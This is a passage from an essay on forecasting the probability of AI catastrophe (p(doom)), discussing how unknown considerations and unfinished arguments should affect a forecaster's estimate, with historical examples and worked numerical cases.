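Careful scrutiny can only test considerations people know about. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which produces more heat inside the Earth, and his figure was far too low. In 1954, an American nuclear test released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million, because the designers had left out an important reaction.

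In both cases the missing factor could push the answer only one way. But a p(doom) could be missing factors that push it either way, since undiscovered ways for AI to cause a catastrophe would raise it and undiscovered safeguards would lower it. A forecaster who knows only that something is missing therefore can't tell which way to move.

The unfinished state of the arguments should make forecasters expect larger changes in their probabilities. Suppose someone at 15% thinks that an unknown consideration will either double or halve their odds. Doubling would take them to about 26%, and halving to about 8%. If they thought these were equally likely, their expected credence would be 17%, so they should already be at 17%. To stay at 15%, they have to give halving about a 62% chance. So a forecaster who doesn't know which way their odds will move can't assume that both directions are equally likely.

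A record of similar discoveries could show which way to update. If newly noticed considerations had usually lowered dozens of earlier risk estimates by more than forecasters expected, that would be a reason to lower the current estimate. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on these estimates at all. If that is right, it is a reason to give a p(doom) less weight in decisions, but not to raise or lower it.

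### Moving now, or calling the number provisional

An expected change is a reason to update now if the forecaster can roughly estimate how the argument might turn out, how likely each outcome is, and what probability of catastrophe they would assign after each. The likelihood-weighted average of those probabilities must also differ from their current one. Finally, they have to trust those later probabilities, or first correct them for any bias they expect.

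Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 30%, and who has read Thorstad's objections and thinks they will probably hold up, meets these conditions unless the 30% already allows for those objections. But a person who reached 15% by using the formula doesn't meet the conditions, even though their estimate will probably fall.

Many people are in neither position. They have heard that the argument has gaps, but have no idea how likely it is to survive or what they would think if it failed. For them, the gaps are only a reason to call their probability provisional.

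Even rough guesses can then help forecasters decide what to think about next. In the example, raising the chance that the argument survives scrutiny from 20% to 60% would raise p(doom) from 10% to 20%. If that chance stays at 40%, doubling the credence they would have without the argument, from 5% to 10%, would raise p(doom) only from 15% to 18%. A forecaster with those uncertainties would learn more by checking the argument than by refining their estimate of p(doom) without it.
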